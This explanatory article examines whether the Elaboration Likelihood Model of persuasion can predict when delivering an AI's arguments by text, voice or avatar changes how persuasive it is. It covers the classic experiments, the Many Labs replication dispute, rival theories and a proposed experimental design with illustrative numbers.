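# Does the Elaboration Likelihood Model predict when text, voice or an avatar changes how persuasive an AI is?

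## What does the Elaboration Likelihood Model say about how people are persuaded?

The Elaboration Likelihood Model (ELM) is a theory of persuasion that the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s onwards. Its main claim is that what persuades people depends on how much thought they give to a message. People who think hard about a message respond mainly to its arguments, while people who give it little thought respond more to simple features of the situation, such as a speaker's title or pleasant manner.

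The theory bears on whether the results of testing an AI system only in text still hold once the system has a voice or a face. Most studies of AI persuasion use typed conversation, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge of their own work in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Yet some AI systems can also speak, and some appear on screen as an animated character. OpenAI rated text and voice separately for GPT-4o, and the two ratings differ (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). The ELM might help predict such differences, since a voice could work as a cue or change how closely people follow the arguments.

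### Measuring persuasion across channels

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of people, objects or issues. Persuasion is any change in an attitude that results from exposure to a communication, whether or not the change is wise.

Experimenters randomly assign some people to a control group to estimate what people would have thought without the persuader. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between the control group and the people exposed to the persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured it this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asking UK adults how far they agreed with political statements before and after a conversation with an AI. Suppose agreement runs from 0 to 100, the control group averages 50, and the people who talked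 to the AI average 58. The persuasive effect is then 8 percentage points, which is the shift in average agreement, not the share of people who changed sides. In some studies, the control group also chats with an AI, but about a neutral topic. This is called an active control, and it removes any effect of chatting itself.

Channel means the form in which the persuader's words arrive: text on a screen, a voice, or a voice with an avatar (an animated character that speaks the words). In practice, these are combined. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared a typed chatbot with an avatar interface that had a visible character, a synthetic voice and spoken conversation. They point out that this kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of the face from that of the voice.

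Interactivity is separate from channel, since both text and speech can be either fixed or conversational. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a typed conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.94 percentage points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, a gain of 41% over the static message's effect. With GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. An experiment that compared a written leaflet with a conversational avatar could therefore find a large difference even if the voice and face had no effect.

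The channel can also change what the two parties talk about. In *Future You* (2025), people conversed with an AI-generated version of their future self by text, voice or avatar. Career and business advice made up more than half of the typed conversations, while the spoken ones ranged more widely over family and the meaning of life. The channel may also change throughput, the amount of content a persuader delivers per unit of time, and claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of delivery have to use content matching, which keeps the words or arguments the same across channels.

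### Elaboration

Petty and Cacioppo built the Elaboration Likelihood Model (ELM) to make sense of conflicting findings about persuasion. By the 1970s, psychologists had tested many features of sources, messages, audiences and channels. Nearly every feature increased persuasion in some studies, made no difference in others and reduced it in others. This was true even of expertise, which one might expect to help a speaker. The cognitive response approach, a leading school, treated audiences as active thinkers and explained little about the many cases in which attitudes changed with hardly any thought. *Psychological processes underlying persuasion* presents the ELM as a way to fill that gap.

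Petty and Cacioppo define elaboration as the extent to which a person carefully thinks about information relevant to the issue, and they treat it as a continuum. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary argues for a tax reform. A listener who elaborates a great deal might go to the library, consult a tax lawyer, rework last year's return under the new rules and list the pros and cons. One who elaborates very little might back the reform because the Secretary seems credible, or reject it because they find any tax rise unacceptable. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

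How closely a person scrutinizes a message depends on motivation and ability. Personal relevance raises motivation, because a mistaken opinion has greater consequences when the matter affects one's own life. Need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, also raises it. Ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge, distraction and how easy the message is to follow. Close scrutiny requires both motivation and ability, so a motivated listener in a noisy room may still have to rely on the speaker's reputation.

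People can think hard about a message and still be biased. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, in which people see the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones, from biased elaboration, in which something pushes their thoughts towards one side. A couple comparing mortgages have little stake in which bank wins and will probably judge the offers on their merits. Parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent may think just as hard, but their strong stake in the answer can bias their thinking.

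Researchers do not agree on how to measure elaboration. Lindenberger's (2025) master's thesis on resistance to persuasion, *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, separates objective measures, which aim to capture how much thinking took place, from subjective ones.

### Arguments, cues and the two routes

When motivation and ability are both high, attitudes change by the central route: people weigh the arguments, and their thoughts in response determine the attitudes they form. When either is low, attitudes change by the peripheral route, through cues. A cue is a feature that can shift an attitude without any scrutiny of the arguments, for example, by attaching a good or bad feeling to the proposal or by permitting a quick inference such as "an expert said it, so it is probably right". The two routes are the ends of the continuum, and Petty and Cacioppo describe a trade-off between them in which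 cues have relatively more influence as people scrutinize the arguments less.

The peripheral route can still involve mental work. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and relates each option to it. The other has not studied, and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer or that "c" has come up twice already. The second student may be thinking quite hard, but this thinking is peripheral because none of it concerns the merits of the answers.

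The theory defines "argument" unusually broadly, as any information, including a picture, that lets a person judge the proposal on the dimensions they consider central. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) describes an earlier experiment on a shampoo advertisement, in which the endorsers' physical attractiveness mattered just as much to people with a stake in the product as to people without one. The experimenters had expected attractiveness to act only as a cue, but they concluded that the endorsers' hair may have served as visible evidence that the shampoo worked. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, which shows how hard it can be to predict whether something visible will be a cue or an argument.

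Experimenters define argument quality by how attentive people react to an argument, which need not match a logician's judgement. They write a pool of arguments and ask a separate group of people to examine them closely. Arguments that produce mostly favourable thoughts count as strong, and those that produce mostly objections count as weak.

### The comprehensive exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the trade-off directly in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was gathering policy proposals, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recordings of them for broadcast quality. Each student then listened over headphones to a recorded case for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

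The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight versions:

- **Relevance.** Half the students learned that the changes would take effect the following year, and half that they would take effect in ten years, long after they had left.
- **Source expertise.** The report came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
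- **Argument quality.** The strong version offered statistics and data, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version leaned on quotation and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who took an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic post.

Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length. This was a deliberate change from *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), which had compared messages with many and few arguments. A listener can notice that a speech has many arguments without weighing any of them, so the number can itself act as a cue. With the number fixed, only someone who thought about the content had a reason to prefer the strong version.

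The students rated the exam on several scales, which the experimenters combined into one standardized score. Higher numbers mean more favourable attitudes. Eighteen other students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High relevance, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High relevance, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low relevance, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
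| Low relevance, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect the listeners, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1, averaged over the two sources. When it would not, the difference was only about 0.3. The source's expertise mattered more when the exam would not affect the listeners. The Carnegie Commission was then more persuasive than the high-school class by about 0.7, compared with about 0.1 when the exam would affect them.

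Statisticians call this an interaction effect because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For arguments, the size of the interaction is the difference between the two differences, 1.1 − 0.3, or about 0.8. Both interactions were statistically significant, though the one for expertise only just reached the usual threshold (p < .05).

This pair of interactions is the ELM's distinctive prediction. Almost any theory of persuasion would fit a finding that experts persuade more than schoolchildren, or that an AI persuades more by voice than by text. The second finding would show that the channel matters, but to test the ELM's explanation, an experimenter also has to vary the quality of the arguments and see whether it affects persuasion more in one channel than in the other.

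Only two of the eight groups were significantly more favourable than the control group, which heard no message, and both had heard strong arguments under high relevance. Under low relevance, students were more favourable when the message came from experts than from schoolchildren, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The control group was also small, and the experimenters added it about two years later at reviewers' suggestion. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones, but those who recalled more did not agree more, which fits the idea that evaluating arguments matters more than remembering them.

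Every student heard the same man on tape, so the experiment did not test whether voice persuades better than text. The students rated his voice quality as part of the cover story, and those ratings barely correlated with agreement (0.04).

### Persistence, resistance and behaviour

Petty and Cacioppo hold that, for the same amount of attitude change, attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist opposing arguments better and predict behaviour better than those formed by the peripheral route. They reason that a person who weighs a series of arguments must repeatedly recall what they already know about the issue, which ties the new attitude to other beliefs and makes it easier to retrieve. Someone who relies on a cue may consult that knowledge once or not at all. Thinking hard may also make people more confident in their conclusion. Peripheral change can still last, on this account,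 if the cue recurs often enough, as in repeated advertising.

Early evidence on persistence weakly supports the model. Chaiken had students read an interview with a likable or unlikable university administrator, and led some to expect a later discussion of the topic. About ten days later, an interviewer posing as a campus pollster telephoned them. Opinion change held roughly steady among students who had expected the discussion, but among the others, the change produced by a likable administrator fell from 2.59 to 1.65 points on a 15-point scale. However, Chaiken's account also implied interactions for initial opinion change, like those Petty and colleagues reported a year later, and these were not significant in her first experiment.

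Under the theory, how long persuasion lasts also gives some evidence of how an AI persuades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had debated policy by text with an AI or a human five to ten months earlier. They had some reason to expect the AI's influence to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to examine the claims. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that the AI was more persuasive because it discouraged thought, but the experiments did not vary argument quality, so they cannot show which route people took.

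The classic studies often measure intentions but not behaviour. Petty and colleagues showed 160 students an advertisement for a fictitious razor and told some of them that they could choose a razor to take home. Attitudes towards the razor correlated more strongly with the stated intention to buy it in that group (0.59) than among students who expected a different gift (0.36). The difference between the correlations fell short of conventional statistical significance, and the study did not measure actual purchases.

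When an AI does the persuading, the link between changing attitudes and changing actions looks weak. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the two effects were uncorrelated across the experimental conditions. A system's score on an attitude test is therefore a poor guide to how many people it could get to act.

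## How well has the model's core finding held up?

The 1981 exam experiment was a single study at one university, so anyone using its logic to test an AI needs to know whether the same interaction appears in other studies and how large it is. Published experiments mostly support its direction. But when psychologists repeated a closely related study with far larger samples, the interaction was either absent or much smaller than in the original. Critics have also long argued that the theory relies on too loose a notion of a strong argument.

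### What the pooled experiments show

In 1989, Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly published an influential meta-analysis on this question, which combined the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. They had noticed that researchers used the word "involvement" for several different things. Outcome-relevant involvement means having a stake in the consequences, as when students hear about an exam they will have to take. Value-relevant involvement means that the issue is tied to a person's deeper commitments, as with abortion. Impression-relevant involvement means being concerned about how one's opinion will look to other people.

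Johnson and Eagly found the ELM's pattern only for outcome-relevant involvement. Strong arguments persuaded people with a stake in the outcome more than they persuaded others, and weak arguments persuaded them somewhat less. Value-relevant involvement made people harder to persuade, and impression-relevant involvement did so slightly. The ELM's pattern was also clearer in experiments by researchers connected with Ohio State University, where Petty and Cacioppo had trained. Those researchers may have been better at writing strong and weak arguments, but the difference could also mean that the effect is fragile.

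Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that the ELM could explain these results without separate kinds of involvement. They argued that any personal connection to an issue makes people think more, and that strong values can also bias that thinking. They objected that many of the value studies compared people who already differed in involvement, instead of assigning it at random. Highly involved people often know more about an issue and hold more extreme opinions, and either could make them harder to persuade. That objection is fair, but their explanation allows involvement to lead to either objective or biased thinking, so it will fit both results unless researchers say in advance which one to expect. This problem applies to AI experiments, many of which use political issues that touch people's values.

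Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis tested the interaction the ELM predicts and supported it. Argument quality had a larger effect on persuasion when conditions favoured careful processing.

However, a meta-analysis inherits the biases of the studies it includes. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, describe a broad consensus that published effect sizes are too large because journals tend to leave out studies that failed to find an effect. Small studies of interactions are especially prone to this bias. Interactions usually take more participants to detect than simple differences do, so in a small sample only an unusually large estimate, often inflated by chance, will reach statistical significance and be published.

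### The Many Labs dispute

The replication dispute centres on a 1983 study in which Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris used need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, in place of personal relevance. They gave students who had scored in the top or bottom third on this trait either strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their own university. Both groups found the strong arguments more compelling, but the gap was wider among the students who enjoyed thinking.

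In 2016 the Many Labs 3 project, which retested ten published findings at 20 universities, included a version of this experiment. Its 2,365 students also rated the strong arguments more highly than the weak ones, but need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of that gap (p = 0.72).

The table gives the size of the interaction in the original study and in two replications, the second a year later. Each percentage is the share of the variation in people's responses that the interaction explains, after setting aside the other effects in the analysis.

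| Experiment | Participants | Size of the interaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1983 | 114 | 17% | 6% to 29% |
| Many Labs 3, 2016 | 2,365 | 0.005% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Replication with a revised procedure, 2017 | 1,219 | about 2.4% | 0.6% to 5.3% |

The overall advantage of strong arguments also shrank, from 59% of the variation in 1983 to 3.3% in Many Labs 3, so the arguments may have differed too little in strength for need for cognition to make much difference. The Many Labs team tested this explanation by comparing sites and found no support for it. It predicts larger interactions at sites where strong arguments had a bigger advantage, but the correlation was negative, though not statistically significant with only 20 sites (−0.39, p = 0.087).

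Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the replicators' methods had predictable consequences. One weakness was the six-item questionnaire for need for cognition, which had a reliability of 0.67, against 0.87 for the original 34-item scale. A less reliable scale separates high and low scorers less clearly, but by the standard correction this drop should shrink the interaction by only about a quarter, far too little to explain the result. The students in the replication, like those in 1983, also read about an exam at their own university, and the ELM holds that a trait such as need for cognition matters less when the topic already gives everyone a reason to think.

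Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested the criticisms in 2017 by running the Many Labs procedure alongside a version they had revised to suit the theory. Only the revised version produced the interaction, which suggested that Many Labs had failed to find it because of its method.

Many of the original replicators then repeated that comparison at nine sites (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*). They too found the interaction with the revised procedure (p < 0.001), but it was much smaller than Luttrell and his co-authors had estimated. They did not find good evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (p = 0.135), but they still recommend using it, with large samples, in future work.

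The interaction is therefore probably real, at least under favourable conditions, but nobody has firmly established why Many Labs 3 did not find it. An experiment needs a little over 300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the 2017 estimate, and about 1,300 if the true value lies at the bottom of that estimate's confidence interval.

These figures apply to need for cognition, a trait that researchers can measure but not assign. The interaction may be larger when researchers manipulate relevance or distraction directly. Many Labs 3 did not test those manipulations, so its result is weak evidence about the 1981 finding.

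### What a failed replication can show

The exam dispute is part of a wider argument about replication in psychology. Stroebe (2019), in *What Can We Learn from Many Labs Replications?*, argues that an exact copy of an old procedure may no longer create the state of mind that the theory is about, because the meaning of experimental materials depends on time and place. An exam proposal that worried students in 1983 might not worry later students. Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, want replicators to test competing explanations of their results, as reviewers often expect of researchers who report a new effect. One possible explanation is that a questionnaire works differently in the new sample.

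Baumeister and colleagues suspect that participants in multi-site projects are often poorly engaged. In their review, only four of 36 such projects in social psychology succeeded, and many had to discard 20–40% of their data. Low engagement would be a particular problem for tests of the ELM, since people who are not paying attention should hardly notice whether an argument is strong.

Many Labs 3 gives this explanation little support. Students completed its tasks in random order, so boredom or fatigue should have affected the exam task less when it came early. *An open review of Many Labs 3*, a blog post on the project's manuscript, points out that none of the effects changed substantially with task order, site or time of semester. According to the post, unseen differences between studies are speculation until someone tests them. Luttrell and his co-authors tested the differences they proposed,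 which made their experiment more useful than more commentary would have been.

Later direct replications of the 1983 study are hard to find. The entry *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only Many Labs 3 and records the outcome as "mixed". It omits both 2017 experiments. In advertising, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues used a replication to question whether the ELM is still relevant, given how much technology and consumer habits have changed (*Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*).

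Research on voices is more favourable to the model. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2024) reports three experiments comparing falling and rising pitch at the ends of sentences. When listeners were moderately inclined to think about the message, falling pitch increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. It also increased the proportion of thoughts about the message and made listeners' attitudes match their thoughts more closely. Because these signs of elaboration agree, they are better evidence for the model than the gap between strong and weak arguments would be alone.

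### Are strong arguments just the ones that persuade?

Critics have objected that researchers using the ELM identify strong arguments in a circular way, by pretesting which ones persuade attentive people. The finding that strong arguments persuade attentive people would then follow from how the arguments were chosen.

The objection is right about that half of the interaction, but the pretest does not determine how distracted or indifferent people will respond. The same arguments could work just as well on them, and then there would be no interaction and the ELM would be wrong. Petty and Cacioppo defend their definition on roughly these grounds. They use argument quality as a tool for detecting how much people are thinking, and they postpone the question of what makes an argument good.

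Using the finding to infer how hard people thought creates a second risk of circular reasoning, though. Suppose a researcher finds that strong arguments have a large advantage when an AI speaks and a small one when it writes, and concludes that speech made people think harder. The researcher cannot then cite the same result as proof that harder thinking increases the advantage of strong arguments. Proving that requires a separate measure or manipulation of elaboration, such as the listed thoughts in the intonation experiments.

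A definition based on effects also leaves open what the strong arguments have in common. In 1988 *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reported an experiment suggesting that the usual materials mix two things, argument strength and argument valence. The distinction draws partly on Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's theory of attitudes, which can be written as

A = Σ bᵢeᵢ

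Here A is a person's attitude towards a proposal, bᵢ is how likely they think the proposal is to have consequence i, and eᵢ is how good or bad that consequence would be. Roughly, an argument's strength affects bᵢ and its valence concerns eᵢ.

Suppose students rate the value of preserving an old tradition at 0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the value of higher salaries at 3. An argument that convinces them an exam is 90% likely to preserve the tradition adds 0.45 to their attitude (0.9 × 0.5). An argument that leaves them 50% sure the exam will raise their salaries adds 1.5 (0.5 × 3). The second argument would probably pass the pretest as the strong one, even though it made the weaker case for its claim. An experiment with such materials might mostly measure whether people notice attractive promises, which takes less thought than checking whether the evidence supports them.

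In the 1990s, the argumentation scholars Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson called for standards of argument quality that do not depend on an argument's effects. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong' And ‘Weak'* (2002) took up this idea, assessing the ELM's own materials with a scheme that sorts arguments by type and attaches critical questions to each. For an argument that explains one event by another, for example, an evaluator asks whether there are reasons to doubt that the event happened. An argument might also fail because it is irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. Evaluators can use this scheme to identify what is wrong with a weak argument, which they cannot do with a pretest, but an ordinary audience may not notice the flaw.

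Audiences are often poor judges of quality in this sense. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's existing beliefs about a political topic influenced their ratings of an argument more than its quality did. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* records one successful replication of that work. Arguments that one group of raters finds strong may therefore seem weak to a group with different politics. Researchers can deal with this by pretesting arguments on people from the same population as the participants, including people on both sides of the issue. Independent standards are still useful for checking that the strong and weak versions differ in their reasoning, not only in how welcome their conclusions are.

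### One kind of evidence or two?

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson accepted that people think hard only some of the time, but they denied that this calls for two routes. In the unimodel they proposed in 1999, cues and arguments are both evidence, and people use both in the same way, by applying a general rule to a particular fact. Someone who believes that experts are usually right, and learns that the speaker is an expert, infers that the speaker is probably right. Likewise, someone who believes that good policies raise test scores, and learns that an exam raised them, infers that the exam is a good policy.

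Kruglanski and Thompson argued that earlier experiments made cues and arguments look different by presenting them differently. The cue was usually a short line about the speaker near the beginning, while the arguments came later and were longer and harder to process. People with little motivation, they argued, used whatever was easy. To separate content from difficulty, they gave some students a long, detailed account of the speaker's background. The speaker's expertise then had more influence on students with a stake in the issue than on those without one, the reverse of the 1981 result. They also showed that brief arguments at the start of a message could sway people who had little stake in the issue.

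Petty, Christian Wheeler and George Bizer replied that the ELM had never equated cues with information about speakers, or arguments with the text of a message. A speaker's long CV takes effort to evaluate, so the ELM also predicts that motivated people will make more use of it. They added that some attitude change does not involve evidence. For example, a product that repeatedly appears alongside something pleasant can become more appealing without anyone inferring that it is better. They argued that researchers need distinctions that a single-process theory leaves out.

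Much of the old evidence fits both the ELM and Kruglanski and Thompson's theory. In a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students with no stake in an issue found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three, while students with a stake did not. According to the ELM, the first group used the number of arguments as a cue, while the second examined their content. Kruglanski and Thompson can answer that the number and the content were both evidence, and that the number was easier to process.

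A better test would match a cue and an argument for length, difficulty and position, and then vary how much people care about the issue. If the two theories differ here, the ELM should predict that the cue loses influence as people care more, and the unimodel should predict that it behaves just like the argument. Researchers would have to classify the cue and the argument beforehand, because the ELM lets one variable play several roles and its defenders could otherwise reclassify an effortful cue as an argument after seeing the results.

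Another approach is to remove a cue's value as evidence. Suppose an AI argues for a proposal in a warm, confident voice, and the experimenter tells some listeners that software picked the voice at random. Listeners who believe this have no reason to treat the voice as evidence that the AI is right. If they infer their attitudes from evidence, as the unimodel holds, the voice should stop influencing them. If it still makes the proposal more appealing, something other than inference is probably affecting their attitudes, as Petty and his co-authors maintain.

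## What does the model predict for text, voice and avatar?

The ELM does not directly predict whether an AI persuades better in speech or in writing. Its postulates concern motivation, ability, arguments and cues, and none refers to channel.

Predicting the effect of a channel therefore requires an added assumption about what the channel does to the listener. According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, any variable, including channel, can affect attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a cue, or by changing how much people think or in which direction. A voice or a face could serve as evidence or as a cue, or it could affect people's ability to think about the message, their motivation to do so, or the slant of their thoughts. These roles lead to different and sometimes opposite predictions.

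The same feature can also play different roles for different people. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains, with twenty reasons to buy the brand listed below. Smokers over fifty who worry about their health may weigh the reasons. For teenage smokers who want to look tough, the scenery may be the relevant information. Older people who do not smoke may simply find the scenery pleasant, while teenage nonsmokers may be impressed by the length of the list.

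### A pleasant voice as a cue

Under the ELM, a warm voice should act as a cue mainly when people care little about the topic or cannot follow what the AI is telling them. The voice's influence then does not depend on the content of the arguments, so a warm voice should make strong and weak arguments more persuasive by about the same amount, and an irritating voice should make both less persuasive.

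Speech might also amplify whatever people already feel about the speaker. Skalski and Tamborini (2005), in *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion*, argue that sound and moving images draw attention away from the arguments and towards the speaker, which should help a likable speaker and harm an unlikable one. They use the heuristic-systematic model, which is similar to the ELM but puts more weight on people using simple rules and careful analysis at the same time. Applied to AI, their argument predicts that speech makes an AI more persuasive to people who like it and less persuasive to people who distrust it. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero.

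Skalski and Tamborini also doubt that channel is the right unit of comparison. They prefer vividness, which depends on how many senses a medium engages and how much detail it gives each. Video on a 10-inch screen and video on a 50-inch screen are the same channel but differ in vividness. If they are right, a result for an avatar on a phone may not hold for the same avatar on a large display.

People can sometimes cancel a cue's influence. In Petty, Wegener and White's *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, a speaker's likability affected people's attitudes unless the experimenters asked them to remove any bias from their judgements. The instruction did not make argument quality matter more, so people seem to have adjusted their judgements without thinking harder about the message. A listener who suspects that a company chose an AI's voice to please customers might make a similar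 adjustment.

### How speech could make thinking harder

Listeners usually can't stop at a difficult sentence and go back to it the way readers can. Robert and Dennis (2005), in *Paradox of Richness*, apply the ELM to this difference. They compare media by social presence, the sense that another person is there, which is high in a face-to-face meeting and low in an email. They argue that media high in social presence reduce people's ability to process a message, because social convention calls for a quick reply and leaves little time to re-examine what the other person said or consult other sources.

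Robert and Dennis expect this loss of ability to matter mostly for complex messages. In one of their examples, a technical director asks a chief executive face to face to fund a highly technical project. Without the time or expertise to evaluate it, the executive may refuse, postpone the decision, or trust the director. Only trusting the director is persuasion by a cue, so a channel that hinders thought does not necessarily make people more compliant. A simple message requires little ability, so they expect people to elaborate on it even in person.

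Their comparison of meetings with emails fits AI only loosely. A typed chat with an AI happens in real time, but users can usually take as long as they like to answer. People speaking with an AI may feel less pressure to respond quickly than they would with a person. A replay button or live transcript would also restore much of their ability to go back over what was said. Text gives readers little advantage if the AI writes faster than they can read. If voice and text differ in persuasiveness because listeners are less able to think through the message, adding a transcript should shrink the difference.

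### Holding attention or distracting from the arguments

Robert and Dennis argue that the same media increase motivation, which is the paradox in their title. People can skim an email or leave it unread, but a meeting requires them to commit a time and often a place. People who agree to a meeting are therefore probably interested already, though random assignment removes that difference in an experiment. Robert and Dennis also argue that it is harder to feign attention when the other party can see you. An avatar might produce a weak sense of being seen, but they had human partners in mind and offered propositions without new data.

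Skalski and Tamborini, by contrast, expect social presence to reduce careful thinking. Both views could be right under the ELM, because elaboration requires both motivation and ability. Someone deciding about their own pension is already motivated, so a voice can add little interest, and any loss of ability should matter more. Someone half-listening to a simple message on a dull topic could easily think it through but has little motivation to, so a voice that holds their attention could make them think more. The same voice could therefore make argument quality matter less in one experiment and more in another.

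Some evidence from outside persuasion research fits this account. Robert and Dennis cite an early meta-analysis of 241 studies in which high social presence made people faster and more accurate at simple, familiar tasks but slower and less accurate at complex, unfamiliar ones. They also cite research in which groups using video spent less time clarifying issues and stayed on task less than groups using only audio. An avatar might therefore distract people from arguments they would have followed from a voice alone. But performing a task differs from evaluating an argument, so these findings are only suggestive.

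A channel should affect motivation most when people have not yet decided how much to think about a message. Petty's slides on the National Cancer Institute (2020) website place these people in the middle of the elaboration continuum, where they first need to determine whether the message is worth processing. A serious, knowledgeable voice might persuade them that it is, while a cartoonish avatar might persuade them that it is not. People who already care a great deal, or not at all, need such a signal less.

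### Slanting people's thoughts, or giving them evidence

When people think hard, the ELM predicts that cues lose much of their direct influence, but a voice could still affect people's thoughts. A listener who likes an AI because of its voice might interpret an ambiguous argument more favourably. Their attitude would then change because their thoughts about the argument had become more favourable, whereas a pure cue would change attitudes without much changing those thoughts. Researchers can look for this difference by asking people to list their thoughts. They should also include some ambiguous arguments, since plainly strong or weak ones leave little room for interpretation.

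A voice or face can also be evidence if it bears on the merits of what the AI recommends. For example, when an AI sells a spoken-language course, its clear pronunciation demonstrates part of the product. In an argument about income tax, clear pronunciation has no bearing on whether the policy is good.

What counts as evidence depends on the listener as well as the topic. Petty and Cacioppo describe research by Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono that compared people who care a lot about the image they project with people who care less. Two coffee advertisements showed the same couple drinking by candlelight, but one promised a cosy evening and the other described the coffee's flavours. Across several products, the image-conscious group would pay more after seeing advertisements about image, and the other group would pay more after seeing advertisements about the product's qualities. Petty and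 Cacioppo regard both groups as taking the central route, because each judged the product by what it considered important. An avatar's appearance might likewise be a good reason for one customer to buy and irrelevant to another.

### A test that can separate the roles

The size of a persuasive effect does not show how the persuasion worked. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model persuades by working out what its target knows and wants. In one experiment, o3 tried to persuade a bot that responded only to relevant information. When o3 had to discover the bot's knowledge and preferences for itself, it did no better than chance. Yet it outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people, which suggests that it succeeded in some other way, such as through rhetoric. The researchers could see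 this only because the bot experiment blocked other ways of succeeding.

For channel, the equivalent step is to vary argument quality. An experimenter could randomly assign people to strong or weak arguments, delivered by text or voice, and fit this equation to the results:

shift = b0 + b1·Quality + b2·Channel + b3·Quality×Channel

Here the shift is the persuasive effect in percentage points. Quality is +½ for strong arguments and −½ for weak ones, and Channel is +½ for voice and −½ for text. With this coding, the coefficients have the following meanings:

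- **b0** is the average shift across the four groups.
- **b1** is the average advantage of strong arguments over weak ones.
- **b2** is the average advantage of voice over text.
- **b3** is the strong arguments' advantage in voice minus their advantage in text.

A cue mainly changes b2, because it adds a similar amount whatever the quality of the arguments. A voice that slants people's thoughts or serves as evidence also mainly changes b2. A voice that affects how much people think changes b3, making it negative if the voice hinders thinking and positive if it helps. Adding an avatar requires separate terms for the voice and the face, so that the experimenter can compare the avatar with the voice alone.

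The numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern. The topic matters to the listeners in the first three rows but not in the last two. Each voice is compared with text on the same kind of topic.

| Channel | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Average | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, high relevance | +10 | +2 | +6 | | |
| Voice that hinders thought | +7 | +5 | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Voice that aids thought | +13 | −1 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
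| Text, low relevance | +4 | +2 | +3 | | |
| Voice that is only a cue | +7 | +5 | +6 | +3 | 0 |

When the topic matters, text and both voices produce an average shift of 6 points, but the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones is 8 points in text, 2 with one voice and 14 with the other. A researcher who averaged over argument quality would wrongly conclude that channel made no difference.

A test that used only strong arguments would show a difference but not its cause. A voice that hinders thought would produce a loss of 3 points, and one that aids thought would produce a gain of 3. At low relevance, a voice that acts only as a cue would also produce a gain of 3. A developer who found that voice added 3 points could not tell whether people had thought harder about the arguments or had just liked the voice.

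The voice results alone are no more informative, because a voice that acts only as a cue and a voice that hinders thought both give +7 and +5. The two differ only when compared with text. The cue raises both figures by 3, while the voice that hinders thought lowers the figure for strong arguments and raises the figure for weak ones.

The same voice could both hinder thought and act as a cue. Suppose the voice that hinders thought is also pleasant enough to add 3 points to every shift, giving +10 with strong arguments and +8 with weak ones. A test with strong arguments would then find no difference between voice and text, because both would produce a shift of +10. With weak arguments, the shift would be +8 in voice but only +2 in text. The ELM makes this combination fairly likely, because cues gain relative influence as people scrutinize arguments less. Such a voice would help an AI most when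 its arguments are weak.

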